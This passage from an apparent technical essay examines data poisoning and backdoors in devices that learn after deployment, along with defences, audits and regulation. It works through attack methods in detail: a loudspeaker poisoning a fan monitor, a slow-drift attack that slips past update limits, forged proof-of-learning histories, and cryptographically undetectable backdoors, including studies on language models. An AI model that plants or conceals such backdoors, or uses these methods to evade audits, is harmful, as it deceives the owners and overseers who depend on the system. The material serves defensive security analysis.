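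If the notes are stored on the device, the attack affects only that device unless it shares them, and wiping its storage removes them. But the maker can't easily search for the same false note on other people's devices. If the notes are stored in the maker's cloud, they can carry over to a new phone or speaker through the owner's account, and a factory reset of the old one may not delete them. The maker can look for suspicious notes across all its users, though this somewhat reduces their privacy.

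TrendAI's *Agentic Edge AI*, a security company's overview, describes household robots that make urgent decisions on board and use the cloud for heavier work. It says learning can happen on the device but more commonly involves the cloud. Samsung, whose Ballie home robot is one of the examples, said it would combine Google's Gemini with its own language models. A robot like that could process speech locally and still store its notes on a server. To know what a reset will erase, a buyer needs the maker to say where the notes are stored.

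### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it removes | Honest learning it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Everything older than a set age | Old lessons that are still true |
| Cleaning the saved examples | Examples that look suspicious | Unusual but genuine examples |
| Reset | Everything learned since a saved copy | Everything learned since that copy |
| Removal of selected data | The effect of data known to be false | Little, if the device kept good records |

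Expiry works even if nobody notices the attack, so it suits unattended devices well. But a monitor that discards everything it learned more than 90 days ago will have lost one summer's data before the next summer begins. Expiry also conflicts with replay, which is meant to keep old examples. For an assistant's notes, the expiry period should start when the assistant saves the note. If each use restarted the period, a false note that came up often would never expire.

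To clean the saved examples, Lin and colleagues first look for bad ones by sorting each class into two groups by similarity. Examples that share a trigger tend to resemble one another, so the method usually treats the tighter group as suspicious. It keeps every example in a class that has fewer than ten, and usually does the same when the two groups are similar in size.

But a tight group can also be legitimate. If a fan usually runs at varying speeds but always at the same slow speed at night, its night readings will form a tight group. Lin and colleagues reduce this loss by correcting the labels of some suspicious examples and using them again, and they report better results than existing methods. Their design relies on a large image network that most small sensors couldn't run.

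Cleaning the store also does not change the model's weights. It stops the stored examples from reinforcing the backdoor further, but the model may already have learned the backdoor, and weight protection may then preserve it. To remove it, the device would need to go back to older weights and retrain on the cleaned examples.

A full reset is the simplest remedy, but it would return the refitted fan board to the state in which it raised too many false alarms. Restoring a recent saved copy loses less of what the board has learned, but it works only if the copy was saved before the attack. Neither helps if the backdoor was in the maker's original model, because a reset restores that model.

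Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the weights before every task and restoring them if a test suggests the task was poisoned. The test measures how much the task changed the network's internal responses, compared with a task known to be clean. At one setting, it caught 80% of the attacks that blurred every class and 60% of those that blurred half the classes. The paper describes the test data as 8% poisoned, but its percentages fit 20 poisoned tasks and 45 clean ones, which would make it about 31% poisoned.

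On those figures, the test wrongly flagged one of the 45 clean tasks. Attacks on a real device should be much rarer than in the experiment. If ten tasks in 1,000 were poisoned, the test would catch six to eight of them and throw away about 22 clean ones. Discarding two tasks at each alarm, as Hu and Duan do, would roughly double the loss from false alarms.

Removing selected data loses the least and can be exact for a simple average. Suppose a monitor has averaged 1,000 readings and arrived at 2.1 mm/s, and the owner learns that 50 of them were false and averaged 4. Without them, the average is

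(1,000 × 2.1 − 50 × 4) / 950 = 2.0

Correcting the monitor's average requires knowing which readings were false and what their values were, but very small devices often discard each reading after using it. Even the corrected average may differ from what the monitor would have learned without the attack, because the false readings may have changed which later readings its guard accepted.

With a neural network, the effects of different examples mix in the same weights. The reliable method is to return to a copy from before the attack and retrain without the false data, which means storing both the copy and the honest data that came later. (Proving to somebody else that the data are gone is a separate problem.)

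A false lesson is much easier to remove if the device stores it in a separate model. In the loudspeaker attack on the fan, the false vibration went into a second model. An owner who knew about the attack could delete that model and lose nothing useful. If the detector had blended the same readings into a single model, the owner would have had to keep some of the false lesson or lose some of what the detector had correctly learned about the fan.

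## Checking what a device has learned

A false lesson is easier to remove once engineers know it is there. They can reliably check ordinary software by comparing it with a correct copy, but they can't check a device's learning this way because nobody has a correct copy of what that particular device should have learned.

### Checking a device that doesn't learn

The maker of a fixed-function monitor knows which bytes should be in its program memory. The maker can run those bytes through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing a single bit of the program produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build another program with the same fingerprint. The maker also signs the program so the board will install only genuine versions.

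A server can check the program on a board in use through attestation. The server sends the board a fresh random number. A protected part of the chip hashes the program memory and signs the hash together with the random number, using a key that the rest of the software can't read. The server then compares the hash with the maker's. Because the random number is new each time, a hijacked board can't reuse an old answer. Attestation is practical on small boards. On a microcontroller tested in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024), hashing 256 KB of program memory took about 0.65 seconds.

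An inference-only device can pass the same test, because its model never changes and the hash can cover it too.

### What a signature leaves open

Suppose two learning monitors hold average vibration readings of 2.03 and 1.87 mm/s, and neither has been tampered with. The server has no reference value to check either average against. Hashing the averages makes checking harder, because 2.03 and 2.04 have unrelated hashes and the server can't detect that they are close. A monitor could send the average itself, but a server that receives 2.50 still can't determine whether the fan really vibrates that much or somebody shook the housing.

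The server could require a signature proving that the approved program produced the 2.50, but the signature would not show whether the program's input was true. In the loudspeaker attack on the fan monitor, the approved program recorded what the sensor reported and started a second model, as its designers intended.

### Replaying the log

If a device keeps every reading it learned from, an auditor can start from the factory state, apply the approved update rule to the readings in order, and check whether the result matches the state on the device. The fan monitor suits this method well because its update uses each spectrum once and involves no randomness. An auditor who reproduces the processor's rounding should therefore get exactly the same weights.

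The difficulty is the size of the log. The detector that Ino and colleagues attacked has 10 units in its middle layer and 800 outputs, so learning changes 10 × 800 = 8,000 weights in each model. At 4 bytes each, they take up 32 kB. The sensor takes 100 readings a second on one axis, and at 2 bytes each the log grows by

100 × 2 × 86,400 = 17.3 million bytes a day

A day of readings comes to about 17 MB, or 540 times the size of the weights, and a year comes to 6.3 GB. These figures assume common byte sizes. A cheap memory card could hold a year of readings, but the 512 KB of flash memory on Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes's board would fill up in about 44 minutes, even if it held no program.

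These figures are for a monitor that never stops learning. Ino and colleagues' detector learns only during a training phase that the owner starts, and an hour of training would add 720 kB. A maker who wants an auditable device therefore has a reason to keep learning periods short.

Replay can expose an intruder who wrote directly to memory, since no logged reading would account for the change. But he may be able to invent readings that do. Raising the example monitor's average from 2 to 2.5 takes 23 readings just below the alarm level, and writing 23 false log entries is no harder than changing the average. To prevent this, the board could send the server a hash of each hour's log every hour. The hash would reveal almost nothing about the readings, but it would let the server detect any later change to that hour's log. An intruder could still invent readings from the moment he took over.

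Replay alone does not detect the loudspeaker attack, because the auditor feeds in the same false spectra, gets the same poisoned model, and concludes that the state is correct. Someone reading the log, however, would see the false peak appear and vanish on a particular afternoon, and the owner could compare that with maintenance records or the motor's current. The owner could also use the log to retrain the model without that afternoon's data.

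Keeping a log undermines privacy, which is one of the main reasons for learning on the device. A vibration log shows when a factory runs its machines, which could be useful to a competitor. A smart speaker's log would contain voice recordings, and a keyboard's would contain messages. A model trained on this data may reveal something about it, but the log contains all of it, and anyone who steals the device also gets the log. Encrypting the log so that only an auditor can read it reduces the risk, but someone must still decide who the auditor should be and how long the device should keep data that its owner might want deleted.

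### Testing behaviour

An auditor can test what a device does now without examining how it learned. If the device handles 3,000 randomly chosen test inputs correctly, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one input in 1,000, because a device with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time.

That conclusion holds only for inputs like the test inputs. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one test input in a million, 3,000 tests have a 0.3% chance of including it. The attacker decides how often the trigger appears in use, so a low failure rate in testing is a poor measure of the danger.

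Targeted tests work better when the auditor can guess what the attacker wants. Playing a recording of an unbalanced blade to the poisoned fan monitor would expose the attack, because the monitor would report "normal". Testing against a library of known faults would be a sensible routine check for any such device, though it would miss faults that nobody had recorded. The auditor should switch learning off first or test a copy, because otherwise the device will learn from the test. A result for one unit may not hold for another, because each has learned something different.

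### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Better tests can't solve the problem in every case. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for a customer who pays somebody else to train a model. The trainer returns a model that seems to work, but secretly keeps a key that lets him slightly alter any input so that the model gives the opposite answer. The paper's two main results rest on different assumptions.

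If one-way functions exist, any training method can yield a model with a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. One-way functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also assumes they exist. To plant the backdoor, the trainer adds a small program that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest and, if it is, changes the answer. An auditor could trigger the backdoor only by forging a signature. Even someone who has seen several triggered inputs can't use them to make another.

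An auditor who inspected that model might notice the signature checker. The second result rules out detection even by an auditor who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. One has a single hidden layer, and its first set of weights is drawn at random and never trained. To plant the backdoor, the trainer draws those weights from a slightly different distribution that hides the key, and does everything else honestly. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can tell these weights from ones drawn normally. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a second type of one-layer network, based on a different hard problem. The lattice-based backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one, because anyone who sees an input before and after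 the change can work out the key.

The results show that undetectable backdoors exist, given those assumptions and a dishonest trainer. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and the stronger result has not been proved for deep networks trained in the usual way. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

The fan monitor has nearly the structure that the second result requires, with one hidden layer and fixed initial weights leading into it. The proof doesn't cover the monitor, because its hidden layer uses a different mathematical function and has only ten units. But the result suggests that a dishonest supplier might hide something in those weights. The person with the loudspeaker can't access them, but whoever programs the board at the factory can. A maker could remove this opportunity by generating the weights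 from a published number with a published formula, so that anyone can recompute them. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly suggest that the customer supply the trainer's random numbers.

A trainer can provably rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, never changes it. On a learning device, the network would then stop adapting, and the owner might notice.

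A recent result is more encouraging about attackers who control only data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies backdoors that enter a model through the labels of its training examples. He proves that a defender can learn the rule that decides what counts as a trigger, given as many such labelled examples as the attacker's training procedure used, from the same source. The defender can do this by running the same procedure. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule too complex for the defender to learn, because the procedure would then fail to install the backdoor.

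Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together as the number of examples grew when the secret rule was simple, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The defender needs full access to the model and examples already marked as triggers, and anyone who has such examples already knows that a backdoor exists. Kaneko states that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting the backdoor. The fan monitor also learns without labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The result does suggest that an outsider who supplies only labelled data can't give a backdoor the cryptographic protection that a dishonest trainer can. An auditor may well miss the outsider's backdoor, but mainly because the auditor lacks the right examples.

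### Proof-of-learning

Large neural networks complicate replay because repeating the same steps on the same data gives slightly different weights. Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in varying orders, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured the difference in weights for an image network trained for 78,000 steps, using a scale where 0 means identical weights and 1 is the distance between two independently trained models.

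| What they repeated | Distance from the original weights |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with the software's randomness reduced | 0.569 |

By this measure, a model produced by faithfully repeating the whole training run looks almost unrelated to the original. Jia and colleagues therefore have the trainer save the weights at intervals, along with a record of which data each step used and a signature of those data. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and accepts the proof if the results fall within a set tolerance. To save effort, the verifier checks only the intervals with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because a forger who skips training is likely to need large changes. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) points out that the verifier could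 be a regulator.

Saving the weights frequently takes a lot of space. The network in the table has about 270,000 weights, or roughly 1.1 MB. Saving one copy per pass through the data takes about 216 MB for the 200 passes, and saving one per step takes 84 GB. Jia and colleagues found that one copy per pass was enough to keep the error well below 1. The fan monitor needs no extra copies, since its replay should be exact.

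The trainer can keep the data private until the verifier asks for it, and then reveal only what the check requires, but repeated checks can still reveal much of the data. By Jia and colleagues' formula, checking one of the 390 steps in each of 200 passes would reveal about 40% of the data, because each pass uses the same examples in a new order. A device that uses each reading once and throws it away would reveal only the share that the verifier checked.

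### Forged proofs

Jia and colleagues designed the scheme to settle who owns a model. Somebody who steals the final weights shouldn't be able to invent a training history with less work than training takes. They argued from theory and experiments that such forgery was hard, but didn't prove it. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported forging valid proofs with significantly less work, by adjusting data points until they appeared to produce the stolen model.

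Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the scheme's inventors, could not get one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks to work (*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, 2022). They found that another attack needed the forger to choose how often the trainer saves weights, which the verifier should decide. They then presented a much simpler attack of their own.

Suppose the stolen model has a weight of 0.50 and the verifier tolerates an error of 0.01. The forger invents a starting value of 0 and lists 100 saved copies, each 0.005 higher than the last. He claims to have trained at a learning rate so low that the weight barely changes. The verifier repeats the first interval and gets 0, while the forger's log has 0.005. The difference is within the tolerance, so the interval passes, and so do the other 99. The forger never trained the model, and the data he lists can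 be random.

Fang and colleagues found that comparing the error with the size of the change stops this attack and all the earlier ones. In the example, an error of 0.005 is as large as the claimed change and far larger than the change the verifier reproduced. They also showed that if a verifier checks only the largest changes, a forger can make those genuine and invent the rest. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure until researchers understand optimisation in deep learning better. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery as an unsolved problem.

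A more basic objection for small devices is that the scheme only tries to make forging a training history take at least as much computation as training. That could be a serious obstacle with a data centre's model. On the fan monitor, however, even a cheap processor can finish training very quickly, so an intruder could run the real training program on invented readings and get a valid proof. The owner needs to know whether the readings came from the sensor, and proof that the computation was done can't establish that.

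### Proofs made inside the device

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes address that question with SLAPP, a design that ties the training to the sensor. SLAPP uses TrustZone-M, a feature of many cheap ARM microcontrollers that divides the chip into a secure part and an ordinary part. Software in the ordinary part can't read or change anything in the secure part, even after an intruder has taken full control of the ordinary part.

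Earlier designs could already prove that a device had run a particular function from start to finish. They could not handle functions that take outside inputs or depend on stored results, and training does both. SLAPP adds a memory. Each time an approved function finishes, the secure part stores a hash of the data it leaves behind. When the next function starts, the secure part checks that the data still match the hash, and refuses to produce a valid proof if anything has changed them in between. For federated learning this gives three steps:

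1. The device proves that it has emptied its set of training data.
2. Each time it takes a reading, it proves that the approved sensor program took the reading and added it to the set.
3. It proves that the approved training program ran on that set, starting from the server's model, and sends back the new weights.

The server can trace every step from sensor to weights without receiving any readings. This avoids most of the privacy risk of a log, but an investigator will have no readings to examine later unless the device keeps them.

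Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes tested SLAPP on a board with a 110 MHz processor and 256 KB of working memory. The trusted code took up 17.5 KB. A proof took 0.67 seconds with a secret key shared with the server, about one second with an ordinary public-key signature, and about 20 seconds with a signature designed to resist quantum computers. In one trial, the board collected 120 hourly readings of electricity use and trained a very small network to forecast demand. Training with proof took 3.8 seconds, including 3.1 seconds for the training program itself.

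The reported added time of under 1% is relative to another secure design, which runs everything in the protected part. Compared with unprotected software, the added time depends on the task. It was modest for training, but for a single reading, the sensor program took 8 milliseconds and the whole exchange took 682, mostly because the device hashed its program memory again.

That hardly matters at one reading an hour. The fan monitor takes 100 a second, so it could not prove each one separately. It might prove each eight-second run of 800 readings, which would take about 8% of its time, but the server would have to send 10,800 requests a day. SLAPP also doesn't let anything interrupt a function while it runs, which is awkward for a device with other urgent work. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest locking the relevant memory instead of blocking interruptions. PEARTS, a 2025 system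 cited in *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), addresses provable execution on devices that have to respond in real time. The 2026 paper itself is about running a trained model, which is simpler to prove than learning.

To save protected memory, the secure part of the design can attach a cryptographic tag to the data and let the ordinary part store both. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes consider this option equally secure. As they describe it, though, an intruder could apparently replace the data with an older set and its old tag, which would still be valid. The device would need a protected counter to detect the replacement.

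In a trial with electricity readings, SLAPP caught all four staged attacks, which altered the software, the stored data or the result. SLAPP claims to distinguish poisoned data from authentic data without error, but this is true only if "authentic" means that the approved program really read the sensor. It excludes invasive physical attacks on the hardware, and nothing in its proof would reveal a false reading caused by sound, so the loudspeaker attack would pass all three steps. Attested training mainly defends against intruders who get into the software. That is still valuable, because such intruders could otherwise set the weights to any values.

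Training on a larger device, such as a gateway with a GPU, won't fit inside a protected area. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) splits the work between a trusted core on the main processor, which holds the random numbers and the model, and an untrusted GPU, which does the heavy calculations. The core repeats a random sample of those calculations to check them. If it repeated 5% of the steps, an attacker who falsified 100 steps would have a 0.6% chance of going undetected, but one who falsified a single step would have a 95% chance. Keeping the random numbers in the core also blocks the method that Goldwasser and colleagues' dishonest trainer used, provided that the owner controls what runs in the core.

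### Comparing one unit with the rest

The owner of many similar devices can compare them and investigate any that differ from the rest. This requires no special hardware and little data. Even full copies of the fan monitor's weights would total only 32 MB for 1,000 units.

Suppose 1,000 monitors have averages that follow a bell curve centered on 2 mm/s, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an attacker has pushed one monitor's average to 2.5. If the owner investigates every monitor at or above 2.5, that will include the poisoned one and about 48 unaffected ones on rougher machines. Raising the limit to 2.9 cuts the false alarms to one or two but misses the poisoned monitor.

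The comparison works better within groups. If the owner compares only fans of the same model, running at the same speed on the same kind of mounting, the standard deviation might fall to 0.1, and a reading of 2.5 would stand out. But narrower groups are smaller, and the unit on the most unusual machine may have no peers. That unit also benefits most from learning, and a rule that resets outliers would keep returning it to a state that doesn't suit its site.

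Neural networks need a different comparison, because two unpoisoned networks can have very different weights and still behave alike. The owner can send every unit the same recorded spectra and compare the outputs. Counting each unit's models would flag the poisoned fan monitor, but it would also flag unpoisoned monitors on two-speed fans.

Fleet comparison also fails when most units share the fault. If the backdoor was in the maker's original model, or reached every device through federated learning, the poisoned units behave alike and a clean one would look like the outlier. A patient attacker can also keep a single compromised unit within the normal range. Where secure aggregation hides individual updates, the server cannot compare devices unless they report separately.

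### Showing that data are gone

After an attack, an owner may want the maker to show that the false data no longer affect the device. A customer who has asked for personal recordings to be deleted wants the same assurance. An auditor can't get it by inspecting the learned state. Suppose a monitor stores only the average of three readings, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The average is 2.0 with or without the middle reading, so the auditor can't tell from it whether that reading was removed.

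Thudi and colleagues (2022) showed that neural networks have a similar problem, in that different sets of data can lead to the same weights. Closeness to a properly retrained model therefore can't prove that a model has forgotten something. Even a full training log can't show whether it has, because a different log that leaves out the data might account for the same weights. They concluded that an auditor can check only whether the maker used a particular deletion procedure.

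Attested execution could supply evidence that a device's model no longer reflects disputed data. The device could prove that it went back to an earlier copy of the model and ran the approved training program on a list of data without the disputed entries. The proof would cover only that device's model, so backup copies of the data and the data's effect on a shared model would need separate checks. Auditing the list would also require keeping the rest of the data, so a device that deletes its readings for privacy can't easily show later which ones it learned from.

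### What each audit offers

| Audit | What it establishes | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash of the software | The approved program is installed | Anything about the learned state | Under a second on a microcontroller |
| Replaying the log | The state follows from the logged readings | False readings, and log entries invented before the device committed to them | About 17 MB a day for the fan monitor, and loss of privacy |
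| Testing behaviour | A low error rate on inputs like those tested | Rare triggers and faults nobody thought to test | Test data and time for every unit |
| Proof-of-learning | The sampled training steps are repeatable within a tolerance | Invented data, and some forged histories | Saved copies of the model and partial retraining |
| Attested training | The approved program trained on data it took from the sensor | False signals at the sensor | Suitable hardware, and about 0.7 seconds per proof with a shared key |
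| Fleet comparison | A unit differs from its peers | Attacks within the normal range or on the whole fleet | Investigating honest units at unusual sites |
| Audit of unlearning | An approved deletion procedure ran | Copies of the data or their effects elsewhere | Old copies of the model and the remaining data |

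## Whether and how far to let devices learn: engineering limits and law

No audit can confirm that a device has learned only correct lessons, so its maker has to decide in advance how much it may learn. The maker can freeze the model and send updates from a central service, let each device learn within preset limits, or let it learn freely and monitor the results.

### Freezing the model

A frozen model is much easier to test. The maker can try one version on labelled data, with engineers on hand to investigate failures, and then install the same version on every unit. A signed hash confirms that each unit still runs it. Someone who shakes the sensor can cause a wrong decision, but only while the shaking continues.

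A frozen model is less accurate when conditions change. Refitting the *TinyOL* fan board in almost the same position was enough to make a fixed alarm threshold unreliable. But learning doesn't always help. In Su and colleagues' tests on damaged photographs, a model that adapted with TENT made fewer errors than a frozen one on two collections but more on the third. These experiments measured sudden changes, so they don't show how quickly a frozen model on a real machine gets worse over several years, which a maker would need to know to set an update schedule.

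Central updates have security problems of their own. The maker needs recordings from the field to retrain the model, and these come through the same sensors that an attacker can reach. If an attacker supplies false recordings and the maker's engineers don't notice, the poisoned model goes to every customer. An intruder may also get into the update system. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. The update had a valid signature, and thousands of organisations installed it.

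Many devices also miss updates because of weak connections or power cuts. Even a recent model can't fit every site. The maker could build a separate version for each fan, but would then have to collect data from each fan and test each version, which removes much of the advantage of freezing.

### Learning within limits

The case for limited learning is that most sites differ in simple ways. A fan on a rough mounting vibrates more than the same fan on a smooth one, and the monitor can allow for that by changing one number. If the maker restricts that number to a range, an engineer can calculate the worst result that any sequence of readings, true or false, could produce. Few other security measures for learning devices offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing what the attacker will do.

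The range has to be wide enough for legitimate sites, though, and an attacker can use all of it. A maker who knows little about where customers will install the device will probably choose a range that is too wide for some sites and too narrow for others.

### Learning freely under supervision

Letting a device learn without preset limits makes the most sense when conditions change unexpectedly or when an opponent is also learning. For example, a jammer that monitors a radio with fixed rules can predict how the radio will behave. If the radio can learn only within preset limits, those limits might rule out the response needed to counter the jamming.

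This approach depends on somebody noticing bad results quickly. A company that runs a spam filter can usually do that, because it sees mail for all its users and they report mistakes within hours. It can also replace a damaged model on its own servers. The owner of a fan monitor gets no corrections until a bearing fails, and may not look at the monitor for months. Letting devices learn freely therefore seems a poor choice for most unattended devices, even if it works well for online services.

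### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best-known attacks on deployed learning systems targeted online services. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of launching it in March 2016, after users got it to post abuse. Some of the posts came from a function that repeated users' words on request, so Tay is a less clear example of poisoning than people often think.

Gmail's spam filter is a better example. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead the filter. They had reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate so that the filter would learn to let similar messages through.

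Researchers carried out the attacks on Wi-Fi cards, plant detectors and the fan monitor as experiments. These show that such attacks are possible, but they don't show how often criminals use them. Somebody who wants to damage a factory usually has easier methods, such as using a stolen password. But an owner could easily mistake a poisoned monitor for a faulty one, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that attacks don't happen.

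### Gates for each update

A device that learns can keep running its current model while it prepares a changed copy, called a candidate, and switch only after the candidate passes several checks. The limits below would suit the vibration monitor, though the numbers are again only illustrative.

1. **A supervised learning period.** A technician inspects the fan and starts a one-hour session, in which the monitor takes 600 readings. It leaves out any that set off the alarm and averages the rest. At other times it learns nothing.
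2. **Bounds on the learned state.** The average must stay between 1.6 and 2.4 mm/s, and may change by no more than 2% in one update. The alarm level is still twice the average.
3. **A trusted test set.** The maker stores recordings of healthy and faulty fans on the monitor. The candidate must sound the alarm for every faulty one, the weakest of which vibrates at 4.5 mm/s, and stay quiet for the healthy ones.
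4. **A fixed safety rule outside the model.** A separate piece of software sounds the alarm at 6 mm/s, whatever the monitor has learned.
5. **A signed snapshot.** Before switching, the monitor saves its old average with a version number and a cryptographic signature, so that the owner can go back to it. This is called rollback.

The software that applies these checks also needs protection, because an intruder who can change it can skip the checks. If the chip has a secure part, it should hold both the checks and the signing key.

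Each gate also has a drawback. The first needs a technician, whose time may soon cost more than the monitor. The fixed rule needs a threshold high enough that no healthy fan triggers it, so it catches only severe faults. If the rule uses the same sensor as the model, padding on that sensor defeats both. A rule based on the motor's temperature would be more independent.

### One update, and a patient attacker

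Suppose the average starts at 2 mm/s. During one session the fan runs slightly rougher, and its readings average 2.03. The change is 1.5%, and the new average lies within the bounds. The alarm level would rise to 4.06, so the candidate still catches the fault at 4.5. The monitor signs and saves the old average, then switches to the new one.

An attacker who wants to hide a fault at just under 5 mm/s needs to raise the average to 2.5 mm/s. If he tries this in one session, the candidate fails the checks on the size of the change and the upper bound, and it also misses the recorded fault. He therefore tries to raise the average by 2% at a time.

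| Candidate | New average | Alarm level | Change from last version | Catches the 4.5 mm/s fault? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest update | 2.030 | 4.060 | 1.5% | Yes | Accepted |
| Attack in one session | 2.500 | 5.000 | 25% | No | Rejected |
| Slow attack, session 1 | 2.040 | 4.080 | 2% | Yes | Accepted |
| Slow attack, session 5 | 2.208 | 4.416 | 2% | Yes | Accepted |
| Slow attack, session 6 | 2.252 | 4.505 | 2% | No | Rejected |

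If the fan's real vibration stays at 2 mm/s, an attacker needs about 12 false readings just below the alarm level in the first session and about 54 in the fifth, or at most 9% of a session. He could supply them in a few minutes, and they would look similar to readings from a fan that is gradually wearing out.

The gates prevent him from reaching his original target. He can take a smaller sixth step, but he can't raise the alarm level above 4.5 mm/s. He has gained a range between 4 and 4.5 mm/s where the monitor would once have sounded the alarm and now might not. Without the faulty recordings, the bounds would let him reach about 4.78 mm/s in nine sessions.

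The time this takes depends on how often the owner allows learning. Five steps take just over a month with weekly sessions and more than a year with sessions every three months. The longer period gives a technician more chances to notice something wrong.

Comparing each candidate with the factory version as well as the last one would shrink the gap. If the average had to stay within 5% of its original value, an attacker could raise the alarm level to at most 4.2 mm/s. But a healthy fan that really vibrates at 2.3 mm/s would also lose the benefit of learning. The test set already has this drawback for fans that vibrate at more than 2.25 mm/s, because twice their average is above the weakest recorded fault.

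The 2% limit can also stop the device from correcting a corrupted average. Suppose the attacker stops after five sessions and all later readings are genuine. At the sixth session, the candidate would bring the average from 2.208 back to 2, a fall of 9.4%, and the monitor would reject it as too large. The same would happen at every later session. If the monitor instead reduced large changes to 2%, the average would recover in five sessions, but an attacker's crude attempts would also partly succeed. It seems better to limit only movement away from the factory value and let the average return towards it freely.

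Rollback helps if someone discovers the attack. The owner has to go back at least five versions, because the latest four contain some of the false data. A monitor that kept only the previous version would restore an average of about 2.16. The owner also needs to know when the attack began, which none of the gates can show.

### The same gates on a neural network

Bounds work less well on a neural network, because individual weights don't mean much by themselves. The fan monitor that Ino and colleagues attacked has 8,000 adjustable weights. A total change of 0.09, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares, could be a change of 0.001 in every weight or 0.09 in one, and the two could affect the alarms very differently. The maker could instead limit the network's outputs on known recordings, but that amounts to another test.

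A test set that included an unbalanced blade would have stopped the loudspeaker attack, since the poisoned detector accepted that fault as normal. A backdoor is harder to stop. None of the test recordings contains the trigger, so the candidate can pass every test, and the monitor then signs it as an approved version.

Storage limits the choice too. Each eight-second recording takes 1.6 kB at 2 bytes a reading, so 100 recordings take 160 kB. Ten snapshots of the detector's weights take another 320 kB. Together they would nearly fill the 512 KB of flash memory on Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes's board, leaving little room for a program. The owner could keep older snapshots on a server, provided the device checks their signatures and version numbers before restoring one.

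A trusted test set also goes out of date. If the owner replaces the fan with a different model, a device tested against the old recordings may reject what it has correctly learned about the new fan. Someone then has to make new recordings, and an attacker who can influence them can corrupt the test. Making these recordings therefore needs closer supervision than ordinary learning does.

### The FDA and medical devices

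Medical regulators faced the problem early because US law requires many devices to go through review before sale. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. It distinguishes "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones, which change with use. The AI devices the FDA had authorised until then were typically locked. A maker who significantly changed one would probably have had to apply again, which would be impractical for a device that changed every week.

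In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a way round this, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in the original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain: a description of the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version that replaced it keeps the same three parts.

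The FDA's 2024 guidance covers devices that change automatically, and accepts that they might do so continuously. The maker should state whether all units will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient, and explain which local conditions justify any local changes. The FDA also suggests boundaries on automatic updates, and advises makers who plan such updates to discuss them with the agency first.

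Several of the recommendations resemble the gates above. The maker should keep test data separate from training data and set the pass mark in advance. The tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which makes slow drift easier to see. If a change fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker should record it and not make the change. The maker should also monitor the device's performance after a change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current text also mentions cybersecurity validation and criteria for rollback. They warn that a device changed outside its authorised plan may count as adulterated or misbranded, which are violations of US law.

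The FDA doesn't set a numerical limit on how far a device may change from its original version. Makers propose the boundaries and the pass mark, and the FDA judges them case by case. That is reasonable given how much devices differ, but it leaves makers with little guidance on how much poisoning a device must withstand.

It is also unclear how a device that learns on its own could meet the testing recommendations. A maker with a thousand labelled patient recordings can test a new model before release. Testing a heart monitor that adapts to one patient would require recordings of that patient labelled with a doctor's diagnosis, and a device with enough of those might not need to learn on its own. The maker could test the update rule on recordings of many patients before sale, but this would not check what the device later learned from a new patient.

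Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Only 72% of those plans reported all the elements the researchers looked for. A plan can also cover updates that engineers make by hand, so the 43 devices don't necessarily learn in use. In late 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. The law permits medical devices that learn after sale, but there is little precedent for how the FDA would judge one.

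### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to more kinds of product. Its definition of an AI system, in *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system doesn't have to adapt to be covered. A monitor that keeps a simple average might not count as AI, even though an attacker can skew that average with false data.

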